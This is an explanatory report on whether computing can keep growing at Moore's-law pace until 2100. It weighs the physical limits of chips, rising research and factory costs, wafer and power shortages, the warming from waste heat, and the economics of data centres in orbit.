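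Extensions of today's technology can reach the market sooner than the usual ten years. IBM expects its new chip with stacked transistors to take as little as five years, according to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026). Reversible chips might also take less than ten years, because they can use existing factories.

Shalf's forecast was partly too pessimistic. He expected improvements to flatten by about 2025, but chips have kept getting better, largely through the specialised designs and new packaging he recommended. He also found many candidates to replace ordinary transistors but no obvious winner, which is still a fair description in 2026.

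A new technology also has to beat the ordinary chips on sale when it arrives. If their efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, it will improve 13-fold in the ten years that a laboratory device takes to reach the market, so a device with a tenfold lead today would be behind by then. This gives investors a good reason to wait until ordinary chips stall, when a lead would last. If they wait, there could easily be a gap of ten years or more between ordinary chips stalling and a new technology reaching the market.

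One replacement for ordinary chips wouldn't be enough to keep growth going until 2100. At the pace of Moore's law, a replacement that brought a thousandfold gain would last 20 years. If the first took over in 2048, the second would have to be ready in 2068 and working in a laboratory by 2058, with research starting between 2038 and 2048. If each replacement brought only a tenfold gain, the industry would need a new one every six or seven years and would have to develop several at once.

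### The outermost limits

Physics also sets limits that apply to any computer, whatever it is made of. Lloyd calculated one of them from quantum mechanics. A system with energy E needs a time of at least

πħ / 2E

to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could do about 4 × 10^22.

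Markov writes that Moore's law could continue for another 150 years before reaching this limit. A direct calculation gives about 225 years, starting from the 5 × 10^16 operations per second that Nvidia's Rubin can do at most and doubling every two years until Lloyd's figure is reached. Markov also cites a limit from the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman on how much computing any civilisation could do in a universe whose expansion is speeding up. Under that limit, Moore's law could continue for 600 years.

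Computing would not reach either limit until long after 2100, but the limits are a poor guide to what engineers can build, because the calculations behind them leave out wires, errors, manufacturing and price. Almost all the energy in Lloyd's kilogram is in the mass of its particles. If all of it became light in a one-litre box, the light would be at nearly 600 million degrees, dozens of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Lloyd warned that computer designers might never reach his limits, however ingenious they became.

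Distance is a more practical constraint. Light travels only 6 centimetres in one clock cycle of a fast processor (a fifth of a billionth of a second), and signals in real wires are slower. Markov describes how this limits computation. In t steps, a signal can reach a number of processors proportional to t² on a flat chip or t³ in a solid block, and each can do at most t steps of work. A job of a trillion steps therefore takes at least about 10,000 steps on a flat machine and 1,000 in a solid one, however many processors it has. Adding hardware increases the world's total computing without necessarily finishing any one job sooner.

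Other technologies have stopped far short of their physical limits because going further wasn't worth the cost. Airliners cruise at about a millionth of the speed of light, and about as fast as they did in the 1960s. Concorde flew twice as fast, but it burned so much fuel and made so much noise that few airlines wanted it.

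## What each further doubling costs in research and factories

Chips could stop improving, as supersonic airliners did after Concorde, if a new generation costs more than buyers think it is worth. The research and factories needed for each generation have become far more expensive since the 1970s.

### Eighteen times the research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density in two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

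Nobody keeps a list of the people who work on Moore's law, so Bloom and colleagues worked from company accounts. They added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Then they divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They defined research productivity as

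growth rate of transistor counts / number of researchers

Transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving every 10.3 years. To keep Moore's law going, the industry had to double its research effort just as often.

The result depends on which research counts. The last column of the table extends each trend from 2026 to 2100.

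| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971 to 2014 | Effort doubles every | Further rise needed by 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the chip-related share at every firm, judged by its patents | 8-fold | 14.5 years | 34-fold |
| All research at chip firms, and the chip-related share at conglomerates (main estimate) | 18-fold | 10.3 years | 145-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and makers of memory or car chips given half weight | 26-fold | 9.1 years | 280-fold |
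| Intel alone | 347-fold | 5.1 years | 23,000-fold |

The Intel figure mostly measures the growth of one company, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The main estimate is more useful, and it implies that the industry would need about 145 times today's effort by 2100. That is probably too low, because transistor counts now take nearly three years to double instead of two, and returning to the old pace would require about 50% more effort.

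The world economy would grow only ninefold by 2100 at 3% a year. Even a research budget that grew ninefold would go mostly into higher salaries, because researchers' pay tends to rise with the economy. Bloom and colleagues count researchers, not dollars. If the world's workforce stays about the same size, 145 times as many researchers would take 145 times as large a share of output. If chip research costs $100 billion a year today, or nearly 0.1% of world output, it would take about 13% by 2100. The world now spends roughly 2% on research of every kind.

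### Objections to the measure

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it's unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues quantify a similar objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because the yearly gain in transistors per chip was over a million times as large in 2014 as in 1971.

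Both descriptions fit the same data, and Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. The choice between them matters for judging whether scientists are running out of ideas, but not for growth until 2100, which depends on what the next doubling costs, however many ideas go into it.

Guzey and colleagues also argue that four plausible assumptions could more than erase the 18-fold rise in effort. Counting only chip-related research, as Bloom and colleagues had already tried, reduces the rise to 8-fold. If half of that research now serves other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise is 4-fold. It disappears if the best engineers have moved into software and those who remain have a quarter as many ideas. If chip firms have also become old and bureaucratic and waste half of their researchers' effort, progress has become twice as easy.

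Bloom and colleagues assumed that weighting researchers by pay would correct for differences in talent, since weaker researchers earn less. That correction is probably too small. Guzey and colleagues note that Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned only about 1.2 times the average graduate's income at Hewlett-Packard in 1976.

In their reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that equally able researchers put no more effort into Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975. Guzey and colleagues themselves call this extremely unlikely and offer their calculation only to show how fragile the 18-fold figure is.

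The assumptions about talent and bureaucracy also don't make chips cheaper to improve, because a company that can't hire the best engineers, or wastes their time, still has to pay the ones it has. Only the first two adjustments lower the cost of a doubling, because they remove research on other things. With a 4-fold rise over 43 years, research effort would double every 21 or 22 years and grow about 11-fold by 2100. On the same assumptions about pay, it would take no more than 1% of world output, which the world could afford. The cost therefore depends heavily on how much chip research serves Moore's law, and the factor of two for other products is only a guess.

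Two studies of the wider economy give the critics some support. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, conclude that much of the fall in research productivity is a temporary effect of less able people becoming researchers as the profession expands. If they are right, productivity should fall more slowly once the expansion stops, but keeping up Moore's law would mean expanding chip research much further. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that firms now get more patents from each unit of research, though less growth once patents are taken into account. A patent can cover a tiny improvement, so this finding has little bearing on what a doubling costs.

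The critics' best point is that we can't predict the cost of the next technology from the history of the last one. Someone studying vacuum tubes in 1945 would not have foreseen the transistor. If a new kind of hardware replaces ordinary chips, its first doublings might be cheap, as those of chips were around 1971. But it would first have to catch up with ordinary chips.

### If AI does the research

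AI could make the shortage of researchers irrelevant if it improves chips and those chips in turn improve AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 18-fold increase in the number of researchers needed to double chip density, but leaves open whether AI researchers would outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

Research effort has to grow about 7% a year to keep Moore's law going, while computing power grows 41% a year at that pace. If AI could do all of this research, a fixed share of the world's computers would supply far more of it than the industry needed.

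AI can't yet do the physical part of the work. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) proposes an automated system that generates chip designs and evaluates thousands of them a week. It argues that human designers leave big improvements unexplored because academics look for publishable novelty and companies avoid risk. Such a system would produce so many ideas that the ability to evaluate them would become the main constraint. The proposal covers only chip architecture, which engineers can largely test in simulation, unlike new transistors and materials.

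Suppose people account for half of a research budget and physical experiments for the other half. If AI did the people's work for free, spending would halve, but if the need for experiments kept doubling every 10.3 years, spending would return to its old level in about ten years. To keep spending down for longer, AI would have to get more out of each experiment. It might well do so, for example by predicting which materials are worth making, but nobody knows how much this would help.

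### Rock's law

TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, spends less on research than on factories. Its operating expenses, which include research, are less than 8% of its sales, while its spending on factories and equipment is about 35%.

According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years (Conversable Economist, 2025). Gordon Moore described this trend and credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board.

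*How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab* (Potter, 2024) puts the cost of a chip factory at $4 million in the early 1970s and up to $25 billion today. At the upper figure, the cost has risen 6,250-fold in about 52 years, doubling every 4.1 years.

If the price of a $25 billion fab kept doubling every four years while world output grew 3% a year, a single fab would cost as much as the whole world's annual output by about 2085. The trend must therefore end or change before then.

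It also combines growth of 3% a year, which excludes inflation, with fab prices that include it. American consumer prices rose about 7.5-fold over those 52 years, so the real cost of a fab doubled only about every five and a half years. At that rate, one fab would not cost all of world output until about 2110. In 2100 it would still cost about a third, so correcting the mistake doesn't make the trend sustainable.

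Recent fabs cost less than Rock's law predicts. Starting from $4 million in 1972, the law gives nearly $20 billion per fab for 2021 and about $46 billion for 2026. Intel began two fabs in Arizona in 2021 for $20 billion, or about half the predicted price each, according to the construction magazine ENR. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* also puts a typical fab at about $10 billion. Micron's planned site in New York would cost up to $100 billion for four clean rooms, or up to $25 billion each, according to AMTS. In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona to build "probably" four or more plants, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). With at least four plants, that averages at most $25 billion each, though some of them will package chips instead of making them.

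These prices vary too much to show whether the cost of a factory has recently been doubling every four years. The factories differ in size, product and location, and announced budgets often change.

### Why cost per transistor matters more

An expensive fab is no problem if it makes enough chips. For each transistor, the cost of the factory is

cost of the fab / (wafers it processes × transistors per wafer)

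where a wafer is the disc of silicon on which a fab prints its chips. Under the old trends, a fab cost twice as much after four years but fitted four times as many transistors on each wafer. The factory cost per transistor therefore halved even if the fab processed no more wafers. Larger fabs that processed more wafers reduced it further. This is how Rock's law and cheaper computing coexisted for forty years.

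Transistor density no longer grows fast enough to offset a doubling of fab prices every four years. On imec's roadmap, density doubles about every seven years, so a wafer would hold only about 1.5 times as many transistors after four years. If a fab's price still doubled in that time and it processed the same number of wafers, each transistor would cost about a third more. After 28 years, it would cost eight times as much.

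TSMC expects A14, its next major generation, to fit nearly 20% more transistors onto a chip than today's N2 when production starts in 2028. If an A14 wafer costs over 20% more than an N2 wafer, each transistor will cost more. A14 should also use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and that saving can be worth a higher price for AI chips, which run day and night.

Specialised circuits and numbers with fewer bits have kept the cost of a calculation falling, but the cost per transistor will matter more as those gains run out.

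So far the industry has coped with expensive factories by sharing them. Conversable Economist describes how companies such as Nvidia and Qualcomm design chips without owning factories, while TSMC combines their orders and keeps its machines busy. This spreads the cost of a factory over many customers, but sharing can't go much further now that one company makes most of the leading-edge chips.

TSMC can easily afford its factories now. It expects sales to grow 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and it keeps about two thirds of its revenue after production costs. But if its sales grew only 3% a year while it built the same number of fabs every year and their price doubled every four years, construction would cost as much as its entire revenue after about seven years. TSMC would build fewer fabs long before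 that, and new generations would arrive less often.

### Where threefold growth comes from

The shortage today is of wafers, not money. AI compute has lately grown about threefold a year, and this growth has three main sources:

- better chips, which multiply compute by about 1.4 a year
- new fabs, which multiply wafer supply by about 1.2
- wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones, computers and other products, which add a factor of about 1.8

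The largest of the three will run out first. AI takes about 60% of the wafers TSMC makes with its 3-nanometre (N3) technology, and should take about 86% by the end of 2027. Going from 60% to 100% would multiply AI's supply by only 1.67, which is less than one year's growth at 1.8 times a year. Starting from 86%, the increase would be just 16%.

High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%. Even if TSMC switched all its other production to high-performance computing, that business would grow by less than half.

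AI designers can also use other generations of chips, so growth won't stop when N3 capacity is full. But all the generations share a limited number of fabs and machines. Once AI has most of the suitable wafers, its compute can grow only as fast as chips improve and fabs expand. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and fab output grows 1.2-fold, so compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year and double every 16 months, still faster than Moore's law. To sustain threefold annual growth, fabs would have to more than double their wafer output every year.

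### What chipmakers are building

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment to between $60 billion and $64 billion, and it kept it there in October. Between 70% and 80% of the money will go to advanced manufacturing, and most of the rest to packaging, testing and older technologies. Its planned investment in Arizona alone now totals $265 billion, though the schedule will depend on demand.

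TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. It plans 13 plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. It is also converting older machines to make N3 wafers. TSMC expects its yearly N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, though from a small base, since N2 brought in only 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter.

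TSMC won't give a budget for 2027, but forecasts range from about $75 billion to $90 billion, or 21% to 45% above the middle of this year's range. Even the highest forecast is far short of double. TSMC needs five to seven years to develop a new technology and bring it into mass production.

Fabs also need ASML's EUV machines, whose supply will probably limit new capacity until at least 2030. At the peak of the Covid boom, ASML could meet only about half of the demand (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*). It then prepared a large expansion, which was well under way by April 2026. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised to avoid becoming a bottleneck "by all possible means", and by October ASML was considering expanding beyond its existing plans.

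Fouquet has good reason to keep customers happy, but he could intend to expand and still not deliver the machines. In July, TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its plans. In October, it said equipment supply was tight but stressed that it had worked with its suppliers well in advance. Both statements may be true, since TSMC could get every machine it ordered and still have ordered fewer than AI companies would like.

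TSMC has some reason to be careful, since chip booms have often ended in a glut and a chipmaker still has to pay for an idle fab. It sends its own staff to American data centres to check that they are being built and will have power. It also plans to wait until 2030 before using High-NA machines, ASML's newest type of EUV machine, because it expects them to be mature and affordable for mass production by then.

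Memory is scarce as well. Van Gerven reports that SK Hynix and Micron, two of the largest memory makers, have said the shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030. AI accelerators are of little use without memory, so making more processor wafers isn't enough to sustain the boom.

Elon Musk wants to build a new plant called Terafab because the chipmakers were willing to expand only at a rate he called "much less than we would like." Intel has joined the project. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, but insists on operating any plant involved. Terafab would also need machines from ASML, so it could worsen the EUV shortage before it adds many chips.

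### Factories and growth until 2100

These shortages matter much more for the boom than for growth until 2100. Over decades, the industry can train more engineers and ASML can build more factories. As long as chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year, growth at Moore's-law pace needs hardly any increase in wafer production.

Expanding factories can't replace improvements in chips for long. TSMC's budget is about 0.05% of world output. If it grew 20% a year, the rate at which fabs have recently expanded, it would pass 1% in about 2045. If chips stopped improving altogether, wafer output would have to grow 41% a year to keep compute doubling every two years. If the cost per wafer stayed the same, a budget the size of TSMC's today would then pass 1% of world output after about nine years and 10% after about seventeen.

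## How much power and heat the growth would bring

While chips become more efficient, electricity use grows much more slowly than computing power. If efficiency stops improving and growth comes only from making more chips, electricity use has to grow as fast as computing power. The power and heat this growth would bring by 2100 therefore depend mostly on how much more efficient chips can become.

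### What AI draws today

The 30 gigawatts usually given for AI's power capacity at the end of 2025 is what data centres would draw if every AI chip ran at full power at once, not a measurement of what they use. Epoch AI calculates it by adding up the rated power of the AI chips sold and multiplying by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that AI-focused data centres used 155 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or about 0.5% of the world's total, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is an average of 18 gigawatts.

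The two figures are closer than they look, because AI's power capacity probably doubled during 2025, averaging about 22 gigawatts over the year, and chips seldom run at full power. The growth rates are harder to reconcile. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the IEA, estimates that AI-focused electricity use rose 50% in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. For both to be right, efficiency would have had to double that year, but it usually improves by about 40% a year. The IEA may be undercounting AI, because some of it runs in ordinary data centres.

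### Forecasts to 2030 and 2050

The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and AI-focused use to triple. It has barely changed this forecast since 2025 despite the rush of investment, because it thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections will hold growth back. It thinks growth could speed up after 2030. The research firm Gartner expects over 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026).

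Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, extrapolate from chip production and investment instead. Epoch AI reports that they find more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity plausible by 2030, about half of it in the United States. They also forecast the power of the largest single training run, which now exceeds 0.1 gigawatts. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, but chips get more efficient and runs get longer, which spreads the work out. With compute growing 4.5-fold, efficiency 40% and duration 15%, power grows by

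4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8 times a year

Their range of 2.2 to 2.9 leads to runs of 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. They did not model whether anyone could supply that much power. The more recent *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts American AI capacity alone at up to 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues, twice the American share in the earlier forecast.

Few forecasts extend to mid-century. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI to GCAM, a model of energy, land use and the economy that researchers normally use to study climate policy. In the paper's main scenario for the United States, energy efficiency never improves, and AI uses about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of all American electricity.

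| Forecast | What it covers | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEA, 2030 | AI-focused data centres, world | 53 gigawatts on average |
| Epoch AI with EPRI, 2030 | All AI, world | over 100 gigawatts of capacity |
| Ostrovsky, 2030 | AI data centres, United States | up to 100 gigawatts of capacity |
| Kim and colleagues, 2030 | AI data centres, United States | 48 gigawatts on average |
| Kim and colleagues, 2050 | AI data centres, United States | 95 gigawatts on average |

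The 2050 figure assumes slow growth in computing. With efficiency fixed, computing only doubles between 2030 and 2050, as electricity use does, whereas at the pace of Moore's law it would grow about a thousandfold. Growth is this slow because the model ties demand for AI to income. When incomes rise 1%, demand for computing rises 2.5%. If demand rose 3.5% instead, electricity use in 2050 would be about 150% higher. Price matters little in the model, and when efficiency improves quickly, electricity use falls to levels that Kim and colleagues call implausible.

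One result from GCAM does apply to 2100. Kim and colleagues found that the date when growth in demand overtakes gains in efficiency can move by decades, depending on how long those gains last.

Compute could still grow quickly under the forecasts for 2030. The IEA expects AI's electricity use to triple in five years, which is about 25% a year. If efficiency also improved by 40% a year, compute would grow about 1.74-fold a year and double every 15 months. Sustaining the boom's pace of 2.5-fold a year would require far more power, about 550 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030.

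### What holds up supply now

Companies can buy chips faster than they can get electricity to run them. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, plots the delays to new data centres on a scale of two to six years. The sources of delay it lists are gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, along with memory and advanced chip packaging.

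Connecting to the grid takes a long time because the operator has to check whether existing lines and power stations can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. Data centre developers make this harder by requesting more capacity than their sites use at first. Data centres also cluster, using about 1.5% of the world's electricity but over a quarter of Virginia's, so the local grid can be full while the rest of the country has power to spare.

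Some American developers plan to avoid waiting for a grid connection by burning gas on their own sites. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects, but according to the IEA only about a fifth have started clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden peaks, so it must install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, so building a private power station may be no faster than waiting for the grid. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas by 2030.

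Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the machines, are scarce partly because AI servers use so much power in so little space. The power density of these servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A rack's demand can also swing by more than half of its rated power within a second, so operators are adding batteries to protect the supply.

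These delays are serious but look temporary. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $900 million a year, while the chips to fill a gigawatt data centre cost over $20 billion. An operator can therefore pay well above the usual price for power, and a high price attracts suppliers. Ostrovsky also cites an estimate that the American grid could handle another 76 gigawatts of demand if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, equivalent to switching off for 22 hours, with all the cuts made at times of peak demand. Operators would have to give up some computing at times they didn't choose, which may be why few do this yet.

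The size of a single site is a harder problem. As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre, at New Carlisle in Indiana, has about 1.04 gigawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The capacity of the largest site has been doubling every ten months. At that pace it would pass 7 gigawatts, the capacity of the largest American power plant, before the end of 2029. Developers could then split a training run between sites linked by optical fibre.

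### One path to 2100

Suppose that compute grows at Moore's-law pace from the end of 2025 and that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years until ordinary chips reach their limit, after a 260-fold gain. AI's power after t years is then

P = 30 gigawatts × 2^(t/2) / G

where G is the total gain in efficiency so far. At first G grows almost as fast as compute, so power rises only 9% a year. In late 2047 G reaches 260 and stops, and from then on power doubles every two years.

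| When | AI's power | Roughly equal to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 30 gigawatts | 0.9% of the world's electricity today |
| 2035 | 67 gigawatts | 2% of the world's electricity today |
| Late 2047 | 210 gigawatts | 6% of the world's electricity today |
| 2056 | 3,500 gigawatts | All the world's electricity today |
| 2061 | 2 × 10^13 watts | All the energy people use today |
| 2073 | 1.2 × 10^15 watts | 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs |
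| 2086 | 1.2 × 10^17 watts | All the sunlight the Earth absorbs |

The added power would be easy to supply until 2047. AI would need 3 more gigawatts in the first year and 19 more in the last. For comparison, the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world electricity demand will grow 3.6% in 2026, or well over 100 gigawatts of average power. After fifteen such years, a forecaster in the early 2040s could easily conclude that energy would never be a problem for computing.

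Eight years after efficiency stalls, AI would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now, and it would need another 1,450 gigawatts the following year. No energy industry that large has ever grown nearly as fast, so growth in compute would have to slow sharply in the 2050s, long before the dates in the later rows of the table.

### How far to trust the path

The energy figures are reliable. People used 177,000 terawatt-hours of energy of all kinds in 2024, an average of 2 × 10^13 watts, and Sharma gets the same number from IEA data. The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight 12,742 kilometres across, at 1,361 watts per square metre, for a total of 1.7 × 10^17 watts. It reflects about 30% of this back into space and absorbs the rest.

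AI's starting point is less certain, but it has little effect on the dates. Counting the 18 gigawatts that AI centres used on average, instead of 30, delays the later dates by about a year and a half. Starting from the end of 2026, when capacity will probably be close to 60 gigawatts, brings them forward by a year or two. Data centres could also become up to 2.5 times as efficient by eliminating the power used for everything besides the chips, which would delay each date by up to 2.6 years.

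How fast efficiency improves matters even less for the later dates, because once chips reach their limit, power use depends on the total efficiency gain, however fast it came. Epoch AI finds gains of 40% a year for the leading AI chips and 26% for a broader group, and a doubling every 2.7 years lies between them. If efficiency doubled every two years instead, AI's power use would stay at 30 gigawatts until 2042. It would then start doubling six years earlier than at the 2.7-year pace, but still pass today's world energy use in 2061.

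The main uncertainty is the total gain in efficiency, which for ordinary chips is estimated at 50-fold to 1,300-fold within one standard deviation. Across that range, AI's power use would pass today's world energy use between 2056 and 2065, and the sunlight Earth absorbs between 2081 and 2091. Each further doubling of efficiency would delay these dates by only two years.

Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine intelligence, because even today's energy supply could run far more of it than people use. This is true at present, when AI uses on average about a thousandth of the world's energy. AI could grow a thousandfold before using all of it, which would take twenty years at the pace of Moore's law if efficiency stayed fixed.

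### What a new kind of hardware would change

Hardware that went beyond the limit of ordinary chips would lower all these figures in proportion. The next table gives AI's power in 2100, assuming compute doubles every two years until then.

| Further gain in efficiency by 2100 | AI's power in 2100 | Roughly equal to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 × 10^19 watts | 130 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs |
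| 1,000-fold | 1.6 × 10^16 watts | 13% of that sunlight |
| 6,500-fold, near the Landauer limit | 2.4 × 10^15 watts | 120 times today's world energy use |
| 1 million-fold | 1.6 × 10^13 watts | 80% of today's world energy use |
| 70 million-fold | 2.3 × 10^11 watts | 6% of today's electricity |

If computing power kept growing at the pace of Moore's law until 2100, even hardware near the Landauer limit would need far more energy than people use now. Only reversible computing could sustain that growth on an energy supply much like today's.

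Slower growth in compute is the other way to stay within that supply. If compute doubled every four years instead of every two, it would grow about 370,000-fold by 2100. With ordinary chips at their efficiency limit, AI would draw some 43,000 gigawatts, about twice the rate at which people use energy now. A world economy nine times as large as today's might barely be able to supply that much.

### Why clean energy still warms the planet

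A computer turns practically all its electricity into heat, and so do lamps, motors and most other machines. The heat escapes to space only as infrared radiation, and the Earth has to get warmer to radiate more. This warming doesn't depend on carbon dioxide, so even a fusion reactor that emitted no gases would warm the Earth.

Waste heat has a tiny warming effect at present. Averaged over the Earth's surface, all the energy people use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, while the carbon dioxide they have added to the air traps about 2.3. The warming from waste heat also fades once the machines are turned off, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

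A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a small amount of extra heat warms it by

ΔT / T = ¼ × ΔP / P

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and P the power it absorbs. Adding 1% to the sunlight the Earth absorbs would raise its average surface temperature of 288 degrees by 0.7 degrees. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the eventual warming would be closer to 2°C. On the path with ordinary chips, AI would reach this point in 2073, when its heat would match the warming effect of today's extra carbon dioxide. Thirteen years later its heat would equal the sunlight itself. Even without the water vapour, the average surface temperature would then be about 69°C.

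Physicists usually make this calculation for the whole economy. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Thomas Murphy of the University of California, San Diego, argued that energy use can't keep growing at its historical pace. At 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century, waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about four hundred years. Murphy concluded that economic growth must end too, since an economy can't produce ever more from a fixed supply of energy. The heat calculation doesn't depend on that conclusion, which many economists dispute because people can value better software or medicine that takes no more energy to make.

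Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam found in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that any technological civilisation whose energy use grows 1% a year has less than about a thousand years before its planet becomes uninhabitable. The limit is that far off only because the growth is slow. Even at 2.3% a year, energy use takes 30 years to double, while AI's would double every two years once efficiency stopped improving.

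Solar and wind power add less heat than other energy sources. Sunlight that strikes dark ground becomes heat anyway, so a solar panel that sends electricity to a computer mostly moves the heat from one place to another. The panel adds heat only where it is darker than the ground it covers, as it usually is in a desert. The energy in wind would also have become heat without turbines. All the energy from nuclear power, fusion, fossil fuels and any power beamed down from space is extra heat.

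Land would limit solar power. A panel that converts 20% of the light yields about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Powering AI would take panels covering an area the size of Spain in 2061, Africa by 2073, and all the land on Earth by 2077.

Forethought's estimate of the upper limit for computing on Earth assumes about 2 × 10^15 watts of power. If reactors supplied it, the heat would come to about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, nearly twice the present warming effect of carbon dioxide. People might decide to accept that heat or to offset it by reflecting more sunlight away, but either choice would affect everyone's climate.

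### Computing in orbit

A data centre in space needs no land or grid connection, and it releases its heat where it can't warm the Earth. In the right orbit, sunlight is almost constant, and Google says a solar panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground.

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. The design groups 81 satellites within a kilometre of one another, close enough to exchange data by laser as fast as the machines in a data centre do. Google also fired protons at one of its AI chips to simulate the radiation in orbit. The memory, the most sensitive part, began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose Google expects over five years. Google and the satellite company Planet planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

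SpaceX has a far larger plan, and in January 2026 it asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Days later it merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, which would add 100 gigawatts annually. In late 2026 no computing system in orbit comes near the gigawatt at New Carlisle. The best-known demonstration is a small satellite that the startup Starcloud launched in November 2025 with a single Nvidia H100 chip.

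People often object that there is no air or water in space to cool the chips. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and each side of a perfect radiator gives off

5.67 × 10^-8 × T⁴ watts per square metre

At 57°C, each side of a radiator emits about 670 watts per square metre, so a flat radiator with both sides exposed would need three quarters of a square kilometre for each gigawatt. The solar panels, at 25% efficiency, would need almost three square kilometres. Real radiators would be bigger and heavier than this because they also absorb some heat from the Earth and have to carry coolant across their whole area. Cooling is an engineering burden, but it isn't what makes orbital computing impractical.

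Weight is a bigger problem, because every kilogram costs money to launch. SpaceX's target of 100 kilowatts per tonne allows 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the chips, panels, radiators and everything else. An Nvidia Blackwell rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts, so the computer alone takes up about 12 kilograms per kilowatt. Engineers could remove much of the steel and copper, but they would also have to make the rest of the satellite very light.

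SpaceX's existing Starlink satellites weigh about 20 kilograms for each kilowatt their panels produce. The table shows what launching that weight would cost, spread over a five-year life.

| Launch price per kilogram | To launch one kilowatt | Per year of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,600, roughly today's | $72,000 | $14,400 |
| $1,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| $200, which Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s | $4,000 | $800 |

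Using a kilowatt continuously for a year costs about $880 on Earth, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Google therefore argues that at a launch price of $200 a kilogram, launching a data centre could cost about as much as powering one on Earth. But this comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, including its panels, radiators and lasers. The owner also can't easily send a technician when a chip fails.

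Independent estimates that include the satellite are much less favourable. The aerospace engineer Andrew McCalip published a calculator in which power, cooling and housing for a gigawatt of computing cost roughly three times as much in orbit as on the ground. It leaves out the chips, which cost about the same in either place, so the total costs would differ by less than a factor of three. A large fall in launch prices could close much of the gap. But electricity is a small part of what AI costs, so free sunlight can save operators only a little. Orbit would mainly attract companies that couldn't get permits or grid connections on Earth at a reasonable price.

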